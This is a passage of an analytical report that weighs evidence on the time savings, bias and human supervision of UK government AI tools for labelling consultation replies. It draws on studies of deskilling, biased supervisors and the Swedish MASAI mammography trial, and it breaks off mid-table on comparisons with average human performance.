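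The department estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the total cost and time of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 replies. Labelling by hand typically takes up more than half of a consultation's budget, so a saving that large would require eliminating nearly all of this work. If officials checked every label, and each check took half as long as labelling the reply from scratch, the saving would fall to roughly 25% to 35%.

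In another consultation, on the future of the railways, officials had already drawn up a list of themes by hand and used CAT's themes only to cross-check it. This may have improved the analysis, but it can't have saved much time.

### Measured and projected savings

DSIT says Consult could help save 75,000 days of analysis a year. According to PublicTechnology, analysing all of the roughly 500 annual consultations now takes that long, an average of 150 days each. Saving all that time would therefore require every consultation to use Consult and nobody to spend any time on themes, checking or corrections. *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) describes the saving in the present tense, although Consult is still officially in testing.

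| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Consult: 19 and 23 seconds per check | Measured from timestamps |
| Consult: 3 minutes against 6 hours | Measured in an early test, with no checking |
| Consult: 2 hours to sort and 22 to check the water replies | Reported, with no unaided time for comparison |
| CAT: 160 minutes to review themes per 100 replies | Officials' own estimates |
| CAT: 15,000 hours and £0.5 million saved so far | Estimated against a full manual analysis |
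| CAT: 50% to 70% of the cost of a consultation | Estimated for a medium-sized consultation |
| Consult: 75,000 days and £20 million a year | Projected, and equal to all the time now spent |

None of these figures comes from timing the whole process both with and without the tool.

Other researchers have made that comparison for related work and found smaller savings. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025) describes a review of research evidence done twice, once with AI and once without. The review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 without, a saving of 23%. AI cut the analysis from 34 hours to 15, and cut scanning and synthesis from 55.5 hours to 34.5. By subtraction, the remaining stages took 41 hours with AI and 28.25 without, which offset almost 13 of the 40 hours saved elsewhere. Because there was only one review of each kind,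 some of the difference may be due to the people who did them.

In *Evaluation of machine learning assisted data extraction for supporting systematic reviews* (2026), the software extracted data from medical papers quickly, but once the time spent writing its instructions and correcting its errors was counted, the work averaged 50 minutes with AI, compared with an hour by hand. The saving might grow on a larger batch of similar papers, because the instructions can be reused. Similarly, a department that asks the same consultation questions every year could reuse its themes.

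Large time savings are possible even when people have to correct the output. The Incubator for AI considers user review and correction essential for Extract, another of its tools, but estimates that Extract roughly halves the time local authorities spend turning planning documents into digital records.

### Saving time by looking less

DSIT presents human review as a safeguard for Consult, but the Scottish reviewers hoped to stop checking every reply. Checking fewer replies saves time, but it also reduces the human review on which the claim of safety depends.

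Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 replies and unaided staff take 36 seconds to label each one, or 100 hours in total. With a tool, staff spend 10 hours on set-up and themes and then check some of the labels. The tool mislabels 1,000 replies, and reviewers correct half of the mistakes in the replies they check.

| Share of replies checked | Hours saved at 10 seconds per check | Hours saved at 20 seconds | Hours saved at 40 seconds | Mislabelled replies that remain |
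|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 89 | 87 | 84 | 975 |
| 25% | 83 | 76 | 62 | 875 |
| 50% | 76 | 62 | 34 | 750 |
| 100% | 62 | 34 | −21 | 500 |

At 20 seconds per check, which is close to the medians for Consult, checking everything reduces the saving from 90 hours to 34. Checking 5% takes three hours but corrects only 25 of the 1,000 mistakes. If each check takes longer than labelling a reply from scratch, as in the 40-second column, checking everything takes more time than labelling every reply without the tool.

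An organisation could ask its reviewers to work faster, but they might then catch fewer mistakes. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers made an average of 0.40 changes per reply when they spent less than five seconds on it and 0.72 when they spent more than a minute. This does not prove that hurried reviewers miss more, because reviewers also spent longer on longer replies, in which the tool could make more mistakes.

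The trade-off is milder when officials need only totals. A random sample of 400 replies takes about 2.2 hours to check at 20 seconds each. If reviewers find mistakes in 10% of them, the rate across the whole consultation is probably between 7% and 13%, and that range is about the same for 500,000 replies as for 5,000. Officials can also use the sample to correct the totals. If the tool assigned a theme to 32% of the sample and reviewers think 25% is right, the tool's figure for the whole consultation is probably about seven percentage points too high. These estimates are only as accurate as the reviewers' judgements, and would be more reliable if reviewers labelled the sample without seeing the tool's answers.

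Checking only a sample of replies does little for someone whose own reply the tool has misread. In a consultation, the misread reply might come from the only hospital to explain how a proposal would affect its patients. The register entry for *Consult* mentions legal concerns about making sure that officials properly read and consider every reply. In decisions about benefits or bail, each unchecked mistake directly affects someone, even if the overall total is correct.

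Some departments still read every reply. DSIT received about 800 when it asked for views on digital inclusion. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025) says officials read them all in full and used Consult alongside extensive manual review. The Incubator for AI's summary says the software helped them identify the main themes sooner, but they still had to read every reply to write the report. Getting the first results earlier may have been useful, but the saving in staff hours was probably modest.

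Organisations can also check mainly the cases an algorithm is most likely to get wrong. Interim results from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second radiologist, showed a 44% fall in reading workload. Targeting checks this way requires a reliable sign of which cases are doubtful, and the Department for Transport found that its language model's internal probabilities did not provide one.

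### Feeling faster and being faster

People who use these tools generally feel that they save time, though such impressions can be wrong by a wide margin. All 15 CAT users who responded to the Department for Transport's surveys were likely to recommend it, and one of the Scottish reviewers said Consult had saved "a heck of a lot of time".

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. It randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

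On those averages, a task that a programmer expects to take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it but feel like 80. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the programmers had to read, test and often discard what the AI wrote. They accepted less than 44% of its suggestions.

The slowdown result is out of date. In February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the original trial were now 18% faster with AI and that newly recruited ones were 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. Coding software has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much time today's software saves. The gap between what people felt and what METR measured is still a good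 reason to time the work rather than rely on people's impressions.

The update also points to a practical problem for organisations. Once staff depend on a tool, they may refuse to work without it, and then nobody can measure how long the work takes unaided. That time is easier to measure before the tool is deployed.

Even a real increase in speed may not produce more of what an organisation wants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging because careless work would probably have led to more reversals. But developers who have to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces, and doubling the changes at the same reversal rate also doubles the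 number of reversals to deal with.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. The extra code may have improved some releases, and some of it may prove useful later. Still, the gain measured by coding activity was up to six times as large as the gain measured by releases.

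Speeding up one stage of a process often shortens the whole by a smaller proportion, because the other stages take as long as before. If labelling takes 60 days of a 150-day analysis, a tool that labels replies instantly can save at most 60 days, or 40%. Publishing a policy sooner also depends on the steps after the analysis, such as a minister's decision, which a labelling tool cannot speed up.

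### Losing the skill to check

A person who checks an algorithm's answers gets less practice at producing their own, and over time may become worse at spotting its mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. The doctors used it for only some patients, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the software was introduced.

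Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

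Patients in the two periods may have differed, because this was not a randomised trial. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The results with the software give this objection some support. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although such software usually raises detection. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could develop a habit of relying on the software that quickly.

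The study is therefore a warning, not proof that AI causes a loss of skill. Where people do lose skill, how much it matters depends on the job. It matters little that accountants are slower at long division than they used to be, because calculators are reliable and always available. The loss matters much more if the organisation relies on the same people to catch the software's mistakes or take over when it fails. Loss of skill also weakens the argument that an organisation can try a supervised algorithm and go back to unaided people if the results are poor, because those people may be worse at the job than before.

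Nobody appears to have tested whether officials who use Consult or CAT become worse at analysing consultations. A department could guard against this by having staff label some replies without the tool. In the example above, labelling 2% of the 10,000 replies by hand at 36 seconds each would take two hours, a small part of the time saved. The department could also use these labels to measure how often the tool and unaided staff disagree.

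### What happens to the time that is freed

Time saved on each case reduces the total workload by less if the number of cases rises. The register entry for *Consult* suggests that cheaper analysis might increase the number of consultations the government can run. If a tool cut the average analysis from 150 days to 60, the present 500 consultations a year would take 30,000 days instead of 75,000, a saving of 60%. If the number of consultations doubled, the total would be 60,000 days, a saving of only 20%, and at 1,250 consultations there would be no saving.

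The public might prefer more consultations to lower spending on analysis, and officials might use the time saved to read difficult replies more carefully. Either could be a better use of the tool than cutting costs. But if a department has promised the Treasury £20 million in savings from staff time, it can't also promise that staff will use the same time to check the tool's work.

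## Is "less biased than people" a sound test?

Being no more biased than unaided people is easier than having no bias at all, but it is hard to prove. An evaluator needs:

- the same cases for the unaided people and the supervised algorithm, or cases randomly divided between them
- a measure of the unaided people's bias
- the same measure for the supervised algorithm, after the supervisors have made their changes
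- a reference answer that does not share the people's bias

Even good studies can lack one of these. The hiring experiment in the Philippines measured bias only by asking applicants whether they felt discriminated against. The New York bail study had a better reference answer, because a missed court date is an event and not a judge's opinion. However, it simulated an algorithm that nobody supervised.

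### How a copied bias disappears

Suppose people read replies from two groups and record whether each reply supports a proposal. They get 10% of group A's replies wrong and 20% of group B's. A developer trains an algorithm on their answers, and it reproduces them exactly, including the mistakes. If an evaluator then uses the people's answers as the reference, the algorithm scores 100% for both groups and appears unbiased, even though it gets group B's replies wrong twice as often as group A's.

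Other algorithms can get misleading scores too:

| Algorithm | Real error rate, group A | Real error rate, group B | Agreement with people, group A | Agreement with people, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the people | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Equally accurate for both groups | 10% | 10% | 82% | 74% |
| Less accurate for group A | 20% | 10% | 74% | 74% |

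In the last two rows, the algorithm's mistakes are independent of the people's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate for the equally accurate algorithm and group B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

Both algorithms with equal scores are biased, one against group B and the other against group A. The two that treat the groups alike score lower for group B, so an evaluator might reject them as unfair.

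Measuring how often people agree can help, but only if their mistakes differ. Two people who independently misread 20% of group B's replies would agree on 68% of them, compared with 82% of group A's, so the evaluator could see that something was wrong. If a shared prejudice led them to misread the same replies, they would agree on all of group B's replies.

### What the tests of Consult and CAT measured

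In the Incubator for AI's test, Consult's F1 scores were almost the same for people who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) and people who did not (0.815). Reviewers changed the labels on 27.0% of replies from the first group and 27.6% from the second.

These figures show that reviewers corrected Consult about equally often for both groups. Consult could still have made more mistakes for one group, because the reviewers started from its labels and may have missed some errors. Suppose a tool mislabels 40 of 100 replies from disabled people and 30 of 100 from everyone else. If some of the disabled people's replies are hard to follow, reviewers may also miss more of the tool's mistakes in that group. If they notice half of the mistakes in the first group and two-thirds in the second, they will correct 20 replies in each. Nothing suggests that this happened with Consult, but the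 test could not have detected it.

The evaluation also gives no figure for how well two reviewers agreed on replies from each group. The Incubator for AI could probably have calculated one from the phase in which two reviewers checked each reply.

A third group, people who preferred not to say whether they were disabled, had a slightly lower F1 score of 0.808. Reviewers found that 5.80% of this group's replies fitted none of the listed themes, compared with about 4.4% for the other two groups. The Incubator for AI considers the difference too small to matter in practice. That is reasonable for the overall results, but this group's replies still fell outside the themes about a third more often. Some of these people may have been disabled and reluctant to say so to the department that runs disability benefits.

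The Department for Transport's test of CAT was blind and covered more characteristics. About 1,200 people answered three questions and gave their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. The department used the majority view of three crowdworkers as the reference answer and calculated an F1 score for each person on each question, 3,612 scores in all. It then used a regression to estimate how the score varied with each characteristic when the others stayed the same.

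The characteristics explained almost none of the variation in CAT's scores. CAT scored up to three percentage points higher for people from Asian and mixed ethnic backgrounds than for white people, but the pattern was not consistent when the department examined each question separately.

The results are less reassuring for people whose main language is not English. CAT's F1 score was about one point lower for them, with a standard error of about two points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from five points lower to three points higher. The department recruited everyone through Prolific, an online platform that requires reasonable English and some skill with computers, so the people for whom CAT is most likely to make errors were probably missing from the test.

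Only 11 participants were aged 70 or over, and only seven had no formal qualifications. Eleven people answering three questions each produce 33 replies. If CAT misread 10% of replies in general but 20% from the older group, we would expect about seven misreadings in that group instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The department acknowledges that it could not analyse these groups.

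It also acknowledges that the crowdworkers' labels may be biased, since people can often guess something about a writer from the writing. The majority vote could make this worse. If someone makes a point in unfamiliar slang and only one of the three crowdworkers understands it, the vote removes that theme from the reference answer. CAT would then score lower for recognising the theme than for missing it.

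Participants in the department's 2023 workshops worried that AI would be less accurate on replies in poor English, but reasoned that people would be too. The department could partly test this with its existing data by comparing how well the crowdworkers agreed with each other on each group's replies with how well CAT agreed with the crowdworkers. This test would miss any bias that the crowdworkers shared.

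A tool can also have equal F1 scores for two groups while overcounting a topic in one and undercounting it in the other. Suppose 20% of the people in each group mention cost in their replies. For group A, the tool finds all of these replies, but only 80% of the replies it labels mention cost. For group B, all of its labels are right, but it misses a fifth of the replies that mention cost. The F1 score is 0.89 for both groups, but an official would read that 25% of group A and 16% of group B had mentioned cost, and might conclude that the policy should do more for group A.

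*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three small language models, found that a model could look acceptable on a coarse measure and still change a study's findings. In the worst cases, the models' estimates of a label's frequency were off by 20 to 40 percentage points.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) found that language models made different mistakes for different kinds of people. The study used interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. The details below come from Ashwin and colleagues' 2023 draft.

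Sociologists labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews, marking each answer for topics such as religious hopes or low educational ambitions. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. All three language models applied most labels too freely, some much more than others. ChatGPT found secular hopes about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them about 1.2 times as often.

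For many of the 19 labels tested, the models' errors were also related to characteristics such as the parent's education or refugee status. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their children, but ChatGPT's labels showed no clear difference. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons than for daughters, which the sociologists' labels did not support. A charity that relied on ChatGPT's labels might have directed its help to the wrong families.

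Random mistakes would probably have done less damage, because they do not favour any group. But *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that ignoring errors of either kind can make real relationships look weaker than they are.

Ashwin and colleagues recommend training small models on the sociologists' labels instead. These models had an average F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT, and their errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 labels. That is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

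However, the researchers trained the small models on the sociologists' labels and scored them against labels from the same team. If the sociologists had misread refugees more often than hosts, the small models could have copied this and still passed the test, like the algorithm in the first example. The sociologists may well have been unbiased, and they knew the setting much better than a language model. But the study had no independent measure of their bias, so it cannot show whether language models are more biased than people.

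The models are also old, although the published version of the study adds the newer Llama 3. The interviews were machine-translated into English, which may have introduced errors. The Department for Transport notes that the study found no consistent pattern across groups, labels and models. An organisation therefore cannot correct for this kind of bias with a standard adjustment, and has to test its own tool on its own data.

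More recent models have shown a more uniform bias in at least one task. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, and all of them rated text in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, as less professional in tone. CAT's developers leave people's characteristics out of the models' instructions, but a model may still infer them from how someone writes. The effect on consultations may be smaller, since prejudice is less likely to affect a decision about whether a reply mentions cost than a judgement of its tone.

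The paper also gives the example of a model that rates "Lakisha" as less employable than "Emily" when the rest of the text is identical. Swapping names like this is useful because it needs no reference answer. An evaluator can test unaided people, the algorithm alone and the two together, then compare the results. But the test detects only bias triggered by the name, and dialect is harder to swap without changing what the text means.

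Who supplies the reference answers may matter as well. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether language models disagreed more with some demographic groups than with others. None of its 21 tests showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. In one of the three datasets, though, a model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators, compared with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. This difference may be due to chance, but an organisation with no Black reviewers would be unable to check.

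### Fair algorithms and biased supervisors

Even if we measure the algorithm's own bias reliably, we still don't know how biased the final decisions will be. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) use a mathematical model to show that an algorithm that looks fairer can lead a biased person to make less fair decisions. They measure unfairness as the difference between decisions about people who are alike except for their group.

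Suppose a manager has to predict how applicants will score on a test. Among applicants with the same qualifications, group A averages 62 and group B averages 58. The manager wrongly believes the averages are 70 and 50. One version of an algorithm takes group into account and correctly predicts 62 for group A and 58 for group B. Another ignores group and predicts 60 for everyone.

With the first version, the manager sees evidence that the groups are closer than expected. If the manager gives this evidence three-quarters of the weight and the old belief one-quarter, the predictions become:

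- Group A: 0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 70 = **64**
- Group B: 0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 50 = **56**

The second version predicts 60, which is the midpoint of the manager's beliefs. It contains no information about the difference between the groups, so the manager keeps predicting 70 and 50. If it had predicted 65, the manager would have raised both predictions by the same amount, and the gap would have stayed at 20.

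| | Gap if the algorithm decides alone | Gap if the biased manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 20 |
| Algorithm ignores group | 0 | 20 |
| Algorithm uses group | 4 | 8 |

Someone who tested only the algorithm would choose the version that ignores group, because its gap is zero. But when this manager uses that version, it does not reduce the bias, while the other version cuts the gap from 20 to 8.

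The result depends on the manager's bias being a mistaken belief. Evidence about test scores would not change the decisions of a manager who simply dislikes group B. The result also depends on accurate data. If past scores understated group B's ability, the version that uses group could confirm the manager's prejudice. And with the version that ignores group, a manager who copied the algorithm's prediction would have no gap. Gillis and colleagues accept that there may be other reasons to keep characteristics such as gender out of an algorithm, and mention legal limits on treating groups differently.

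They also ran an experiment in which people estimated how well others had done on a maths test, given each test-taker's age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average score of similar test-takers, calculated either for men and women together or for each separately. Those who saw the combined average rated women lower than men overall, while those who saw separate averages rated women and men about the same.

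These results are preliminary. The bias also seems to have come from misunderstanding how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, not from rating women lower than men with similar profiles. The women had done better than the men, so rating the two equally underestimated the women. A test that looked only for a gap between the ratings would have missed this bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues, who work mostly at the European Commission's research centre, also tested how supervision affects discrimination. Because some of the recruitment and banking professionals in their experiment worked without AI, the researchers could compare supervised algorithms with unaided people:

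| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| AI that ignored gender and nationality | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| AI that used both and favoured men and Germans | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Even when either AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Over many choices, this small influence was enough to turn a bias in favour of women into a bias in favour of men.

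Comparing only the size of the bias could hide this reversal. If the unaided professionals favoured women by five percentage points and those using the discriminatory AI favoured men by five, an organisation could truthfully say that the AI had not made its decisions more biased, even though some women had lost jobs or loans as a result.

The nationality result fits Gillis and colleagues' model, since an AI that ignored nationality did not correct the professionals' existing bias. The gender result fits less well, because an AI that ignored gender did reduce their bias. People's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

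An organisation might also have chosen the discriminatory AI for its accuracy. The models that used gender and nationality classified about 92% of applicants correctly, compared with about 85% for the models that did not. The researchers had only 528 applicants to train and test the models on, so both figures may be too high.

### Harsh marks that teachers left in place

Supervisors may also correct an algorithm's mistakes more readily in one direction than in the other. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and was told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The mark was too harsh in half of the cases, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other half, where it deserved 2. Teachers could easily work out the correct mark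 from a list showing which answers were right and wrong.

The researchers measured the distance between the teacher's final mark and the correct one, which they call the "grading fairness gap". Despite the name, it is not a difference between groups of students.

| | Average distance if mark came from a colleague | Average distance if mark came from an AI | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
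|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the distance was 22% larger if teachers thought it came from an AI. That estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, and the plain averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the effect was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes fairly large effects in either direction.

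The direction of the error matters if an algorithm is harsher on some groups than on others. Suppose an AI gives a 5 to work that deserves an 8, and makes this error for 10 in every 100 students in group A and 20 in every 100 in group B. Before anyone checks the marks, the average student has lost 0.3 marks in group A and 0.6 in group B, a gap of 0.3. If teachers know the marks came from an AI and correct them as they did in the experiment, the gap falls to about 0.16. If they think a colleague gave the marks, it falls to about 0.14. In this example, supervision removes about half of the gap in either case and is only slightly less effective with the AI label.

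The experiment did not compare groups of students, so it did not measure whether real supervision works equally well for each group. Every teacher saw an existing mark, so it also cannot show whether supervised AI marking is more or less biased than ordinary, unaided marking. Each teacher marked only one piece of work, without the pressure of a full pile, and the correct answer was unusually clear. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and tiredness could make teachers rely on an AI more or less.

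The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. An organisation should not assume that its most enthusiastic users of AI will be the best at supervising it.

### What a smaller gap can hide

Suppose evaluators solve all these problems and know the true error rates for two groups. They still have to decide what "less biased" means.

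| | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| First supervised algorithm | 18% | 20% | 2 points | 1.1 |
| Second supervised algorithm | 2% | 14% | 12 points | 7.0 |

The first algorithm has a much smaller gap than unaided people, but only because it treats group A worse, which does not help anyone in group B. The second has a larger gap but makes fewer errors for both groups. Someone who cares most about equal treatment might prefer the first, while someone in group B would have good reason to prefer the second. An organisation that says only that its algorithm is less biased than its staff has not explained which of these it means.

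Donahue and colleagues used a model to show that one group can end up worse off even when the average error falls. They also show that adding an algorithm can widen the gap in errors between groups, and they identify conditions that prevent this.

The result of a bias test also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose a tool misreads 5% of replies from young men and older women, and 15% of replies from older men and young women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for men, women, young people and older people. An evaluator who checked gender and then age would find no bias, although the tool misreads young women's replies three times as often as young men's. Testing every combination would reveal this, but the groups become very small as more traits are combined. CAT's test had too few people over 70 to analyse them even as a single group.

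A broad category can also hide differences. Consult's test put everyone with a disability or health condition together, so a person with back pain and a person with a learning disability fell into the same group. If the tool misread only the replies of people with learning disabilities, the average for disabled people might hardly change.

Finally, comparing error rates leaves out how many people the decisions affect. Suppose a benefits office's staff check 1,000 claims a year, half from each of two groups, and wrongly suspend 4% of group A's and 8% of group B's. The office then buys software that lets it check 100,000 claims a year. With supervision, the rate of wrongful suspensions falls to 2% for group A and 3% for group B.

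| | Claims checked per group | Wrongful suspensions, group A | Wrongful suspensions, group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff | 500 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Supervised algorithm | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |

The gap in error rates has fallen from four percentage points to one, but the number of additional families in group B who wrongly lose money has risen from 20 to 500. If the office had checked the same 1,000 claims as before, the software would have reduced that number to 5. The extra harm comes from the decision to check more claims, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. If many offices use the same software, the same families may also wrongly lose money repeatedly, because its errors are correlated across offices.

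Larger scale can also help the group that fares worse. If the software looked for families who were not receiving money they were entitled to, checking 100,000 claims instead of 1,000 could benefit thousands more people in both groups, even if it still overlooked group B slightly more often.

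## How to design a comparison that can support a decision

The MASAI trial is probably the best test so far of a supervised algorithm against the people who would otherwise do the work. It tested whether AI could help radiologists read breast cancer screening scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 opted out of the trial.

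In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. After a first look at scans scoring 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas. Radiologists made every decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests.

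The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each scan to one of the two groups after the radiographer had taken it. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew the assignment, so it could not influence who took part or the quality of the images. The radiologists knew, because some scans came with AI scores. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the radiologists keenest on AI could not choose the AI group.

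Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for false alarms and workload come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | Two radiologists, no AI (52,872 women) | Radiologists with AI (53,043 women) |
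|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Scan readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening, was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

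### Deciding in advance what counts as "no worse"

The researchers chose the interval cancer rate as their main outcome, although the share of cancers found at screening gave a more impressive result. That share can rise without helping anyone. If the 76 extra cancers in the AI group had all been growths that would never have caused symptoms, and interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share would still have risen from 73.8% to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%.

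Some evidence weighs against this explanation. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the mildest non-invasive type than the control group. However, 33 of the extra invasive cancers were low-grade, so some may have posed little danger. Interval cancers are a better test because screening failed to catch them and they tend to be more dangerous.

The researchers also had to decide how many additional interval cancers would be acceptable in return for less work. They set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of quality at which a new method still counts as no worse than the old one. To pass, the AI group had to meet this condition:

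upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (rate with AI / rate without AI) < 1.20

The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but would have failed with a margin of 15%.

A "no significant difference" result would have been much weaker evidence. In a trial a tenth of the size with the same ratio, the confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 2.25. The difference would still not be significant, even though AI could have more than doubled the number of interval cancers. An organisation that tests a tool on a few dozen cases and finds no significant loss of quality may have learned very little.

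Choosing the margin is a value judgment that statistics cannot settle. In the control group, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, so a 20% increase would mean about 35 more in every 100,000 women screened. Someone has to decide whether nearly halving the reading workload justifies that increase, and to do so before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a margin that the tool has already met.

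The trial also had an interim safety check. Radiologists normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if the rate with AI fell to 3. After the first 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it, so they continued.

### What the trial left open

The trial shows that this way of using AI can cut the number of readings without making screening much worse, and it probably makes screening better. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, and nobody has yet compared deaths, so Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* overstates the result by calling it the first time AI had improved outcomes for breast cancer patients.

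The study compared two complete ways of screening, which is the comparison a hospital needs to choose between them. But it does not show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the scans. It also does not show whether two radiologists with AI would have found still more cancers, because no group tried that.

Nobody timed the readings. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that rate, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. The saving would be smaller if radiologists take longer over each scan when they read alone and have AI marks to examine.

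In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, points out that the trial used one AI system and one make of scanner, that most of its radiologists were experienced, and that the researchers did not assess cost-effectiveness.

England is now running its own trial, which will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist will still read every scan, and that the health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present system.

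### Which people to compare with

The Swedish trial used a pair of radiologists as the comparator because that is what the women would have had without AI. A single radiologist would have been easier to beat on quality. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

The time saving depends even more on the comparator. Screening with AI took an average of 1.15 readings per woman, including meetings to discuss difficult scans, compared with 2.07 without it. A clinic where one radiologist reads each scan would therefore save no readings by copying the Swedish system and might need slightly more, though it could still find more cancers.

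An organisation that wants to use a tool across a whole office will usually want to compare it with the office's average performance. But averages can make an algorithm look more skilled than it is, as Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) show in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*. Here is an invented example in which two doctors look for risky pregnancies:

| | Risky pregnancies caught | Normal pregnancies wrongly flagged |
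|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 90% | 40% |
| Relaxed doctor | 50% | 10% |
| Average of the two doctors | 70% | 25% |
| Algorithm, set to the same false alarm rate | 77% | 25% |

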